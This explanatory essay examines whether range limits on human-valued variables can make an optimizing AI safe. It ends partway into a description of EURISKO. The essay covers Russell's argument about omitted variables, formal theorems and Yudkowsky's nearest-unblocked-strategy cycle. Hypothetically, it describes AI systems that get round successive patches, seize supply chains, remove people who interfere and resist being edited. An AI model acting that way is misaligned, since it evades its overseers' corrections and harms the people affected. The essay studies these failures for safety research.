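# Nearest unblocked strategies when an AI is held to ranges on a list of things humans value

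## The proposal to keep what people value within its normal range

A range limit is a rule that some measurable feature of the world must stay between a lower and an upper bound. Several AI safety researchers have suggested that such limits could make a powerful AI system safe even when its goal is crude. The system would be free to pursue its task as long as the things people value, such as their health and the quality of their air, stayed roughly within their normal range. This proposal has two well-known ways of failing.

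### Optimizers, limits and penalties

An optimizer is a system that searches over plans and picks the one that scores highest on its objective, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome. A delivery company's route planner is an optimizer. Its objective might be the number of parcels delivered in a day, and its variables, the measurable things that can take different values, include the speed of each van and the hours of each driver. The feasible set is every combination of values that is physically possible. A constraint, or hard limit, rules out some of those combinations. If no driver may work more than nine hours, the planner can't choose a route that takes ten, however many parcels it would deliver.

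A penalty is weaker than a limit. It subtracts points for the tenth hour, but the planner still picks the ten-hour route whenever the extra parcels are worth more than those points. Sometimes no penalty gives the same result as a limit, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) show in *Position* with a small example. The goal is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to make cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below one half. As x grows, cos x falls and sin x rises, so the best permitted choice is x = π/6, where sin x reaches one half and cos x is about 0.87. Suppose a penalty replaces the limit, and the goal is to minimize cos x + c·sin x, where c is a fixed weight. For any c below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the permitted level. For any c above 1, it is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and the original objective has its worst possible score. No value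 of c gives π/6, because the combined curve bulges upward over the whole interval and its lowest points are always at the ends.

The simpler safety problem with penalties is that an optimizer can accept one to gain something else. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of a language model that should never produce unsafe responses but, when trained with a penalty, produces a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness. A limit at least sets a level that outsiders can check. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that penalties suit soft preferences, and that a model that meets a constraint on its training data may break it on new data.

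### The proposal in three steps

With these terms the proposal is short.

1. Name the variables people care about, or have a system learn them from people.
2. Read off the range that each variable occupies now, or has occupied in the past.
3. Forbid every plan that would push any of these listed variables outside its range, and let the optimizer do its task with the plans that remain.

In symbols, the optimizer picks the plan p that maximizes its task score u(p), subject to aᵢ ≤ vᵢ(p) ≤ bᵢ for each listed variable i = 1, …, k. The term vᵢ(p) is the predicted reading of variable i under the plan, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the ends of that variable's normal range.

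This proposal has no single founding paper, and its scattered versions disagree about where the ranges come from and what belongs on the list. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) imagine a great many variables (billions, by their estimate) that form a "box" within which the AI must manoeuvre. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever turned the AI on. The box suggests a hard limit, but their formula, U = u − μR, applies a penalty instead, where R measures how far the AI shifts the probabilities of the variables' values and μ sets the weight of that shift. They cap the task score u so that no amount of success can outweigh the penalty for a large disruption. They choose their variables for breadth, and most are not things people value.

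This version of the proposal puts things humans value on the list, and one reason to prefer it is that a penalty on change in general may not separate the changes that matter from those that don't. Impact measures are penalties of this general kind, meant to work without a list of what matters. Victoria Krakovna, who has done much of the research on them, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure that took no account of human values would probably not be useful. A cleaning robot disturbs dust and may disturb a vase, and a physical description of the two changes doesn't show that the vase is the one to leave alone.

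Armstrong later sketched a way to find the difference without writing down a full theory of value. In *AI, learn to be conservative, then learn to be less so*, the agent would study what typically happens in situations like its own. It would learn, for example, that people mostly eat the sushi they order and seldom put precious vases on unsafe conveyor belts. In *A single principle related to many Alignment subproblems?* (2025), the pseudonymous writer Q Home proposed narrowing the candidate variables to those humans can easily understand or influence, arguing that people cannot form preferences about things they cannot consider. One commenter objected that friendship is partly a relationship with a mind one never fully understands.

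### Why the idea attracts people

The main attraction of range limits is that they seem to require far less information from the designer than specifying a safe objective in full. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives conditions under which virtually any objective that scores consequences leads to catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Specifying a safe one would require a prohibitive amount of information. With range limits, the designer doesn't have to decide how to weigh clean water against friendship, only to notice that people value both and can live with the present levels. But a list of variables with bounds is also information, and the proposal's success depends on how much of it safety requires.

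People can also set range limits without knowing the ideal level. Economists disagree about the best rate of inflation, but history shows which rates societies have survived intact. But a normal level may be a bad one. Armstrong expects a first version of his learning agent to be far too conservative, and gives the example of an AI surgeon that hurts its patients to keep pain after operations at its usual level. Some ranges should therefore have only an upper or a lower limit, and deciding which ones already requires a value judgement.

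In biology, homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps its internal conditions stable while its surroundings change. Billman (2020), in *Homeostasis*, explains that Walter Cannon, the physiologist who coined the word, built it from the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because he meant stability within a range of values. The usual mechanism is negative feedback, in which a departure from the range triggers a correction. James Watt's steam governor works this way. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and move a valve that reduces the flow of steam.

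The analogy deserves some caution. Burggren and Wang (2026), in *Beyond canonical homeostasis*, argue that the impression of tight regulation comes partly from studying mammals, and that many animals hold some variables steady while others swing widely. This can happen even in mammals. When captive dolphins held their breath, the pressure of carbon dioxide in their blood rose from 54 to 84 mmHg. Living things therefore keep only some variables in range, and natural selection had a very long time to remove animals that regulated the wrong ones. A larger gap in the analogy is that a governor has one valve and does not search over plans, so it is good evidence that a machine can hold a variable steady but hardly any evidence about what a capable planner would do to hold it steady.

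### Pihlakas's case for homeostatic goals

The clearest statement of the range idea is Roland Pihlakas's essay *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* (2025), which distils blog posts going back to 2017. Pihlakas makes the range part of the goal. An ordinary objective in this literature has no upper limit, so more paperclips always score higher. A homeostatic goal has a target range, and overshooting it counts as failure just as undershooting does. Pihlakas treats this as a stricter demand than easing off near the top, because too much of a good thing harms even the objective the agent was pursuing.

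The simplest formula adds up squared misses:

U = −Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − sᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the current value of the i-th objective, sᵢ is its target (the "setpoint") and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose that food and water each have a target of 10 and a weight of 1. An agent that adds the two amounts is indifferent between 10 of each and 20 of food with no water. Under the squared formula, the first scores 0 and the second scores −200. Large misses lower the score disproportionately more than small ones, so the agent does best by attending to whichever need is furthest from its target.

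An agent told to make 100 paperclips is supposed to make about 100 and then stop. The design is also meant to keep any single objective from justifying enormous effort, because that effort would push other objectives off target. Pihlakas also expects such an agent to accept correction, but this assumes that the agent is built to take for granted that its targets may change, and the essay lists the handling of changing targets among its open problems. The squared penalties are soft constraints, but they act more and more like hard ones as the misses grow. Pihlakas reports 15 years of successful use of such set-ups in workforce planning, but the software in that domain can do little except move shifts around. In Pihlakas's own later tests, language models often drifted from such targets in long runs.

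Stuart Armstrong, in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, accepts that a modest target looks safer than a maximum and then finds a hole in it. Let an AI run a factory with a target of 15 widgets and the score −(v − 15)², where v is the number it makes. In an uncertain world it maximizes the expected score, which splits into two parts:

E[−(v − 15)²] = −var(v) − (E[v] − 15)²

Ordinary competent work can make average output 15, which brings the last term to zero. The variance term reaches zero only if output never fluctuates. Machines break and suppliers fail, so the AI can keep raising its expected score by building spare capacity, taking over its supply chain and, in the extreme case, removing people who might interfere. Giving every output from 20 to 30 widgets the same top score does not remove this incentive. The expected score then depends on the probability of staying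 in that range, which more control over the world will usually raise.

A commenter on Pihlakas's essay similarly argued that an AI that is mild only because effort is unpleasant to it could copy its own code, delete the part that makes effort unpleasant, and let the copy build a fortress around the paperclips. Pihlakas replied that homeostasis is one of several necessary properties and was never meant to be enough alone. An agent with many objectives would also have to weigh the fortress against its other objectives, because the walls use up resources and any harm they do counts as a miss on another objective.

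This reply works, but only when the damage shows up in a variable the agent tracks. Pihlakas comes close to acknowledging this. Where some objectives take strict priority over the rest, the essay advises including in the priority group every objective on which extreme losses would be undesirable. Following that advice requires a complete list of such objectives.

### Two ways to fail

A list can fall short because it omits something people value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, the optimizer will often set the remaining unconstrained ones to extreme values. Suppose an AI has to produce as many smiles as possible while keeping health and income within set ranges, but the list has no range for the size of a smile. *Edge instantiation*, an article on the former explanatory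 website Arbital, observes that the solution with the most smiles makes each one as small as possible. The AI would then fill the world with microscopic smiles while keeping health and income in range.

A list can also fail to prevent a harm that its writers foresaw. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is human happiness and which begins planning to give people heroin. Its programmers notice in time and add a penalty meant to rule out that plan. Expressed as a range limit, the penalty makes "doses of heroin administered by the AI" a listed variable with an upper bound of zero. The AI then gives people cocaine instead, which keeps every listed variable within its range. The new plan is the nearest unblocked strategy, the plan most similar to the banned one among those the ban does not cover.

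Both failures involved something missing from the list, the size of smiles in one case and cocaine in the other, but they differ in what the designers knew. In the case of the smiles, the designers had overlooked something of value, and somebody could in principle have pointed it out. The programmers in the heroin story had seen the danger and included a measurement to detect it, but the measurement covered only part of the harm.

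The natural response to either failure is to bring the listed variables closer to what people care about. One could add the size of smiles, or replace "doses of heroin" with "drug use" and then with something like "wellbeing". Each step does bring the list closer, but the optimizer still has a measurement to keep in range and many possible plans for keeping it there. Would enough such variables remove the problem, or only move it to whatever the newest ones fail to capture?

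## Why valued variables missing from the list go to extremes

Russell wrote on Edge.org that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the stories of the genie in the lamp and of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for rather than what he wanted.

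*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) points out that optimizing an incomplete criterion can be enough to push omitted variables to extremes, even if the system is neither hostile nor deceptive. Range limits constrain only the listed variables, so Russell's remark applies to whatever the designers left off. But he wrote that this happens "often", and some omitted variables do stay where they are.

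### Why the best plan lies at an edge

Suppose an objective always rises with output, and output uses up a resource such as money, land or energy. The best plan uses all of the resource, because any remainder could produce more output. The plan therefore lies on the boundary of the feasible set, where some limit prevents further gain unless the optimizer takes resources away from something else. Taking them from a variable that isn't in the objective doesn't lower the score, so the optimizer keeps taking until that variable reaches its floor.

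A missing variable can also go to a high extreme. If a factory warms a river as it produces more, an objective that counts only output gives no reason to stop the warming at any temperature. The mathematics below treats every variable as something people want more of, so the variable would be the river's coolness, and the harmful extreme would again be the lowest possible value.

*If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, supports Russell's claim with the fundamental theorem of linear programming. This theorem covers linear objectives on regions with flat sides, such as polygons. If a best score exists on a polygon, at least one corner attains it. The page calls Russell's result certain in this setting, which slightly overstates it. If x and y each lie between 0 and 1 and the objective is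 x alone, every point with x = 1 is equally good, including the one where y is ½, so the optimizer doesn't need to change y. But if x + y also can't exceed 1, the only best point is x = 1 and y = 0. The two variables then compete for a shared resource, which drives y to its extreme.

### A factory with 100 units to divide

A small example shows how much harm an omission can do. Suppose a factory AI divides 100 units of a resource among its output and four other things people value, say the workers' health, clean air, quiet and a nearby forest. Each of the five now gets 20 units. The AI maximizes output, but it must keep each of the other four between 15 and 25 units if it is on the list. An unlisted one can fall to 1 unit.

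Let people's utility, the number that measures how well off they are, be the sum of the natural logarithms of the five amounts:

U = ln x₀ + ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃ + ln x₄

Here x₀ is output and the other terms are the four attributes. The logarithm makes each unit matter more as the amount shrinks. Going from 20 units to 19 lowers utility by about 0.05, while going from 2 to 1 lowers it by 0.69. Today's utility is 5 ln 20, or 14.98, the most that 100 units can provide.

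The AI takes 5 units from each listed attribute and 19 from each unlisted one. If m attributes are listed, output is 96 − 14m and utility is ln(96 − 14m) + m ln 15.

| Attributes listed | Output | Each listed attribute | Each unlisted attribute | Utility | Equal shares that would be as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, before the AI acts | 20 | – | – | 14.98 | 20 |
| 0 | 96 | – | 1 | 4.56 | 2.5 |
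| 1 | 82 | 15 | 1 | 7.11 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 68 | 15 | 1 | 9.64 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 54 | 15 | 1 | 12.11 | 11.3 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | – | 14.52 | 18.3 |

The last column shows utility converted back into units. With nothing on the list, output is almost five times as high as today, but people are as badly off as if all five amounts had dropped to 2.5. With all four attributes listed, people are still slightly worse off than today, because the AI pushes every listed attribute to the bottom of its range.

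The floor of 1 prevents much of the possible loss in this example. Suppose three attributes are on the list and the fourth can fall to a smaller amount b. Utility is then ln(55 − b) + 3 ln 15 + ln b. At b = 0.01 this is 7.53, so one omission does nearly as much damage as three did when the floor was 1. With no floor, utility can fall without limit as b approaches zero, until the fourth attribute is added to the list. The AI gains less than one extra unit of output by lowering that attribute from 1 to nearly 0.

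If people's utility is instead the sum of the five amounts, it is 100 today and in every later row, because each unit taken from the forest becomes a unit of output that people value just as much. With logarithms, the AI makes the same one-for-one exchange, but the exchange gets steadily worse for people. When the other three attributes are already at 1, reducing the forest from 2 units to 1 raises output from 95 to 96, and people lose about 66 times as much utility from the first change as they gain from the second.

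Every transfer in this example is a loss because the factory starts from the best possible division. If it had started with only 5 units of output and 23.75 of everything else, the first transfers would have made people better off. An incomplete objective can therefore seem to work for some time.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, used a model to work out how far the factory's result generalizes. In the model, a person can change the world only by giving a robot an objective. Economists call this kind of arrangement a principal-agent problem. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* traces the connection to work such as Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper on employees whose actions an employer can't fully observe. A contract can't cover every situation, because drafting is costly, people make mistakes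 and some terms are hard to enforce. An AI's objective is incomplete for similar reasons.

The model describes the world by L numbers, one for each attribute people care about, and makes these assumptions:

- A state s is affordable only if C(s) ≤ 0. The function C measures how much of a common budget the state uses. It is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything leaves less for the rest.
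- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ below which it can't fall.
- People's utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in all L attributes.
- The robot's objective, the proxy, is continuous and strictly increasing too, but it depends on only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. It never changes.
- The robot moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states, and the proxy score eventually gets as close as anyone likes to the highest value the feasible states allow. If there is no highest value, the score grows without limit. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot searches.

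A preliminary result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its floor. The proof uses the same exchange as the factory example. Suppose one omitted attribute is still above its floor. Lowering it slightly frees some of the budget without changing the proxy score, and using that budget on an attribute the proxy counts raises the score. So the state was not the best one available, and the robot would not have settled there.

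This result also covers range limits. In the factory, the proxy is output alone, so the other four attributes all count as omitted. Putting one of them on the list raises its floor from 1 to 15, and the AI pushes it down to 15. Range limits only change how far the AI drains valued attributes, not whether it drains them.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a world with the omitted attributes at their floors may not be bad. It isn't bad in the linear version of the factory, for example. Their main theorem therefore requires that, for every utility level u, the set of states that are within budget (C(s) ≤ 0) and have U(s) ≥ u be compact. Here, compact means that the set contains its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually exceed the budget or lower utility below u.

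If the condition holds, any fixed proxy that omits at least one attribute can leave people arbitrarily worse off. For any utility level u, however low, and any omitted attribute k, there is some number B such that whenever the floor of k is below B, the robot eventually brings people's utility down to u or lower. The condition is also necessary. When it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy and a path along which the robot raises the proxy score to its limit while people's utility keeps returning to u or better.

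The proof that the condition is sufficient starts with the set of all feasible states in which people have at least utility u. This set is compact, so one of its states has the highest proxy score. Lowering attribute k slightly in that state frees resources to raise an attribute the proxy counts. If the floor of k is low enough, the new state is feasible, and its proxy score is higher than that of any state in the set. The robot's proxy score must eventually also exceed the highest score in the set, and from then on people's utility is below u.

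In the factory with three attributes listed, utility drops below zero once the fourth attribute falls to about five millionths of a unit, so B is about 0.000005 when u is 0. (Logarithms are defined only for positive amounts, so the floors in this model approach zero instead of minus infinity, but the argument is otherwise unchanged.) A lower u requires a lower floor. The theorem doesn't predict unlimited harm in a world where the omitted attribute can't fall very far.

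The proof should worry anyone writing a list, because it holds if even one attribute is omitted, whichever one that is, and for any search method that is thorough enough. A proxy that counts 999 of 1,000 attributes fails by the same argument as a proxy that counts one.

Compactness is an abstract condition, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a more familiar one that guarantees it. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

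(∂U/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ)

An attribute's sensitivity is how much people's utility rises for each unit of budget spent on it. The guarantee requires that every attribute's sensitivity never increases as the attribute grows, and that it tends to zero. Utility and cost must also each be a sum of separate terms, one for each attribute, and the cost of a further unit must never become negligible. In the factory, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/xᵢ, which falls towards zero as required. In the linear version it is always 1, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

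Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the pattern with a system that recommends content online. People care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, so the best division is 5 of each, for a total of 20. The designers' proxy contains only the first two, since well-being is extremely hard to measure. Optimizing the proxy raises total utility at first, but utility then levels off and falls, and the same happens whichever two attributes the proxy contains. If the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, it is highest when both are about 7.07 and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14.1. The loss is limited because squares grow again below zero, so pushing diversity into negative numbers would use up part of the 100 instead of freeing more of it.

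The theorem also depends on the proxy staying fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain if they keep revising the proxy or if the robot holds the omitted attributes constant.

### Neth's weaker conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the result about floors but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when a proxy does harm. Neth analyzes what he calls subset proxies, which leave out at least one attribute people value. A proxy can also count every attribute but trade them off at rates people would reject. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) finds conditions under which these tradeoff proxies can be catastrophic too.

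One of Neth's objections is that compactness is too weak to show that anyone ends up worse off than today. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y, both at least zero. Their utility is x + y, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. Optimizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If the world starts with 3 of each, utility drops from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, but in the second, beauty can't fall below zero, so people lose less beauty than they gain in happiness.

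Neth also finds the condition too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower limit. With such a function, there is some u for which every feasible state has utility of at least u, and the set of those states stretches to infinity. But a lower limit does not make the proxy safe, as Neth shows by passing x + y through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes every number into the interval from 0 to 1. Compactness now fails, although people rank all states exactly as before and optimizing the happiness proxy still leads to the same corner.

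A linear case shows another reason not to read too much into a failure of compactness. Suppose utility is x + 2y and the budget is x + y ≤ 5, with neither variable allowed below zero. As Neth points out, maximizing y alone also maximizes utility. Compactness requires every incomplete proxy to be ruinous, so it fails here. But maximizing x alone can reduce utility, for example from 8, with 2 of x and 3 of y, to 5, with 5 of x and none of y. A designer who has left something out therefore can't conclude from a failure of compactness that the particular omission is harmless.

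Neth proposes two conditions that do this, the weaker of which he calls Minimal Balance. It holds if, in every feasible state that is best for people, at least one omitted attribute is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy sends all the omitted attributes to their floors, so the result can't be best for people. This conclusion is modest because the result may still be better than the current state.

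Actual Balance is the stronger condition. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. The optimizer then ends in a worse state than where it began. The logarithmic factory meets this condition because, if the forest falls to 1 unit and the remaining 99 are divided as well as possible, utility is 12.84, compared with 14.98 today. The linear factory fails it because a state with only a remnant of forest can be exactly as good as today.

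These conditions also assume less about utility. Compactness depends on its numerical size, whereas Actual Balance only requires that people can say which states are better than others, and Minimal Balance only requires that there is a best state. This makes Actual Balance the most useful of the three for judging a list. People can apply the theorem by discussing, for each missing item, whether any amount of the things the AI provides would make up for having as little of that item as is physically possible. The answer is plainly no for clean air and probably yes for the number of umbrella stands in the world.

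Neth also measures the harm in two ways. The ideal loss is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state the proxy leads to. The actual loss uses today's state instead of the best feasible one. In the happiness example that starts with 2 of each, the ideal loss is about 2.4 and the actual loss is −0.25, which is a small gain. The ideal loss is also the most utility worth giving up to find out what people really value and maximize that instead.

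One response is to require acceptable results on many proxies at once. *Alignment via Generalization* proposes something similar, in which each proxy has its own threshold for acceptable loss, and this closely resembles a list of range limits. Neth grants that a set of proxies can help, but it can still miss attributes that nobody can measure.

### When omitted variables stay put

Both sets of conditions allow for harmless omissions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise says that not every proxy becomes harmful when optimized. The effect depends on the measure, the choices available and the environment.

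An omitted variable is safe from this mechanism if it shares no resource with the objective. In the earlier example, the optimizer had no reason to move y until x and y had to share a budget. Similarly, chess openings and the water supply compete for very little, so a program that looks for better openings on one computer has almost nothing to gain from draining a reservoir. This protection shrinks with far more capable systems, because they can put more of the world to use. In the longer Edge.org passage reposted by FHI, the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Russell adds that a sufficiently capable system will acquire physical and computational resources to succeed at its task. Such a system could use the reservoir's water to cool more computers and find better chess openings with them.

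An omitted variable may also help the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell exclude this by assuming that every attribute uses up budget on balance, but healthy workers do make more goods. Suppose the factory's output instead equals m⁰·⁹h⁰·¹, where m is the units spent on machinery and h the units spent on the workers' health. With nothing listed and the other three attributes at 1, the AI has 97 units to divide between machinery and health, and it spends a tenth of them, 9.7, on health. That is much better than 1 but less than half of today's 20, because the AI keeps the workers only as healthy as production requires. If robots can replace the workers, the AI loses this reason to keep them healthy, and health falls to its floor.

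The optimizer can't influence every variable. The factory AI, for example, can't change the tides. Neth considers a similar possibility, in which other forces keep pushing an omitted attribute back up, and warns against relying on it. A more capable system may be able to easily influence a variable that a less capable one can't.

Keeping a listed variable in range may not protect an unlisted one, even if the two have always moved together. Perhaps towns with good incomes have usually had good parks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that such a correlation doesn't establish that maximizing one quantity will maximize the other. People observed the correlation among the plans they ordinarily chose, and the result about floors explains why it may break under optimization. If a plan with good incomes and no parks frees land for the objective, a thorough search will find that plan,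 even if nobody has ever chosen one like it.

Uncertainty might restrain an optimizer too. The essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that Russell's claim holds only if the optimizer knows its environment perfectly. A system that maximizes paperclips can't be sure that its plan is best, since the universe might contain unknown physics or hostile rivals. An intelligent system would therefore avoid states it can't reverse and spend its early efforts on learning. In the textbook picture, the optimizer can indeed jump to any point, whereas real actions close off later options.

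This argument affects the timing more than the outcome. The essay's author still expects the AI to convert the world into paperclips eventually, and concedes that it might treat eliminating humanity as reversible if it stored human DNA. One commenter replied that learning also uses resources. An AI that wants to know what is in distant space has a reason to turn much of the Earth into a telescope. A cautious AI would preserve what it might need again, which may not include a valued variable missing from the list.

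### The objection from deep learning

Another objection is that modern AI systems don't behave like textbook optimizers. Developers build them by deep learning, which adjusts the parameters of a large network, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the network scores well on training examples. These parameters mostly don't go to extremes, although Russell's reasoning implies that they should, since nobody specifies what each one should be. In one theoretical limit, where networks become infinitely wide, the average change in a parameter during training goes to zero.

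This is a fair description of networks, but it doesn't contradict Russell. The n variables in his claim describe the world a system acts on, such as the amount of forest or the health of workers. Parameters are part of the machine that chooses the actions. A factory's control software could have moderate parameters and still order the forest cleared.

This reply doesn't address a stronger form of the objection, which is that training a system hard to score well on a measure doesn't ensure that the system will seek high scores. Developers trained GPT-3, an early large language model, to predict text, yet it shows no desire to make its own text easier to predict. If someone asks it to choose its own training material, it doesn't pick the most predictable passages. Human brains also work to reduce prediction errors, yet people don't spend their lives in dark rooms where nothing surprising happens.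 So we can't conclude that a trained system will drive a variable to its floor just because the training objective omits it.

The theorem applies to a system to the extent that the system searches over plans and picks the one with the highest score, whatever the score measures and wherever it came from. A network may have learned an objective quite unlike the one its developers trained it on, but if it searches hard for plans that serve the learned objective, the exchange argument applies to everything that objective leaves out. The search can also take place outside the network. If a language model proposes a thousand plans and a simple program keeps the one with the highest predicted output, the two together are an optimizer, though a weaker one than the theorem assumes, because they can only find extremes that appear among the thousand.

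## How an optimizer finds a close substitute for a forbidden outcome

The exchange argument covers things that designers leave off their list, but it doesn't explain the heroin story, in which the programmers foresaw the harm and banned it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to study the risks of advanced AI, analysed that failure in the Arbital article on nearest unblocked strategies.

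### How a patch leads to the next bad plan

Yudkowsky describes a cycle. In round i the AI has an objective Uᵢ, and the best plan it can find is Xᵢ. The programmers see that Xᵢ is bad, so they add a penalty Pᵢ, or patch, which they intend to exclude Xᵢ and everything like it. The new objective is

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ

where Pᵢ is a large negative number for every plan the patch covers and zero for all others. (A range limit is the special case in which Pᵢ is minus infinity outside the range.) The AI's best plan is now Xᵢ*, which looks acceptable. Later the AI becomes more capable, and more plans come within its reach. The best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ is then Xᵢ₊₁, which is very similar to Xᵢ and differs just enough to escape the penalty. Xᵢ₊₁ is the nearest unblocked strategy, and the programmers now need another patch.

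A patch can therefore pass every test its developers run. Xᵢ* ranks highest only because the AI hasn't yet thought of anything that scores higher. This is why Arbital warns about the short-term incentives of AI development: a team that has to get today's system working will stop patching when the visible problems stop.

The heroin story continues well past cocaine. The AI's objective measures happiness by the state of people's brains, and at first the AI organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. The 100-point penalty for heroin is the first of six patches.

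| The programmers penalize | The AI's next bad plan | What the patch left out |
|---|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Give them cocaine | Other drugs with a similar effect |
| The AI giving people any drug on the official schedule | Invent a new happiness drug | Drugs nobody has made yet |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Build a separate machine to give them heroin | Other machines |
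| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Pay humans to do it | Human helpers |
| Anyone giving people happiness drugs against their will | Run advertisements for heroin | Consent won by persuasion |
| An AI persuading people to use drugs | Alter brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates | Chemicals the body makes itself |

After the sixth patch, the AI goes back to the garbage, and everything seems fine. By the time it finds the last plan in the table, it has become too capable for anyone to edit if it resists.

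Each patch excluded the plan that the programmers had just seen, but the objective still counted a drugged brain as a happy one, which was what made all seven plans attractive. The fifth patch also shows that writing patches broadly can cause new problems, since the programmers had to word it so that the AI wouldn't try to shut down the nicer parts of psychiatric hospitals.

The story is invented, and the programmers in it are quite lucky. They notice every plan in time, and for six rounds the AI neither deceives them nor resists being edited. Arbital acknowledges that the ending might not be fatal if the AI reliably kept checking new kinds of plan with its users, but advises against depending on that.

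### Three conditions, tested on two games

Yudkowsky expects this pattern only when three conditions hold. First, the system chooses plans by their consequences, or searches in some similar way, so the reasons for choosing the banned plan also favour plans like it. Second, the domain is rich, with too many neighbouring plans for the designers to be sure they have described them all. Third, the designers have no exact specification of what they value in that domain.

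Suppose a designer forbids a tic-tac-toe program from playing in the centre. The centre lies on four of the eight winning lines, each corner on three and each remaining square on two, so no other square can fully replace it. The designer can confirm this by checking all nine squares. Although the program chooses moves by their consequences, the ban works because the domain isn't rich.

Chess is rich enough that nobody can list all the good moves. If a designer forbids a strong program from playing a particular winning move, it will often find another that wins in much the same way. This is harmless because the program has an exact test for checkmate, so the substitute also leads to a real win. The third condition therefore determines only whether a close substitute is a problem, not whether one turns up. Arbital contrasts this with a very early chess program that keeps moving its queen to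 the right edge of the board for some strange reason. If its programmer forbids that, the program may well move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

The second and third conditions hold in the real world, and whether the first holds depends on which system the designers choose. Yudkowsky illustrates the richness with the word "poisonous". To a person this is one simple idea, but the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated shape. People compress such sets into single words without noticing, so an instruction like "make people happy, but not in some weird, worthless way" sounds short and clear. Designers write patches because they can't give an AI everything that "worthless" covers. If they could, that one instruction would replace all the patches.

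This is a strong argument against a perfect patch, but an imperfect one may be enough. To stop an AI from drugging people, a designer needs a concept wide enough to cover every plan of that kind that would score higher than an acceptable one, not a full theory of human value.

### Why the neighbours of a banned plan score well

Stuart Armstrong points out in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* that an AI was about to carry out the banned plan because it scored highly, so similar plans are likely to score highly too. Suppose the banned plan scores 100, the best acceptable plan scores 40, and, on some measure of distance between plans, the score falls by at most 5 for each unit of distance from the banned plan. A plan at distance d then scores at least 100 − 5d, so any plan less than 12 units away outscores the best acceptable plan.

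Now let the ban cover every plan within a radius r. If r is less than 12, any available plan just outside the ban beats the acceptable one. With r = 4, for example, a plan just outside scores about 80 or more, twice as much as the plan the designers hoped for. In general, if the score falls by at most L per unit of distance, the ban must reach at least

(score of the banned plan − score of the acceptable plan) ÷ L

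The ban must cover at least this much, and even that may not be enough. If the score actually falls by only 2 per unit, neighbouring plans up to 30 units away still win, and a quite different plan far away might score 90. An optimizer takes the highest-scoring plan that remains, and the calculation doesn't show that this is the nearest one. "Nearest" is a rule of thumb about where high scores tend to be.

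The neighbours are harmful only if harm also changes gradually. Suppose people rate the heroin plan at −100, and their rating improves by at most 4 per unit of distance. Every plan within 12 units then rates −52 or lower, and every plan less than 25 units away has a negative rating. But sometimes a single ingredient causes all the harm. A robot cook that may not use peanuts for an allergic guest can make a very similar sauce with sunflower seeds, and the guest is safe. Bans work well in such cases because they cover exactly the plans that cause harm.

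Programmers who patch one plan at a time write many small bans instead of one large one. Suppose each covers a radius of 1. Together they must cover every available plan within 12 units of the original. If plans differ along a single dimension, 12 bans are enough. In two dimensions the areas show that it takes at least 144, and in d dimensions the same comparison of volumes gives at least 12ᵈ. For ten dimensions that is about 62 billion. (This assumes that available plans fill the whole region. If they are sparse, as in tic-tac-toe, a few bans may do.)

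### Eurisko and the rules of a wargame

A real program called EURISKO went through two rounds of patching in the early 1980s. The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built it at Stanford to discover new concepts and rules of thumb, and he describes it in a paper also titled *EURISKO*. He applied it to Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of futuristic warships. More than 100 pages of rules govern the designs. A ship has about 50 adjustable features and a fleet can include up to 100 different ships, so nobody can check every possibility.

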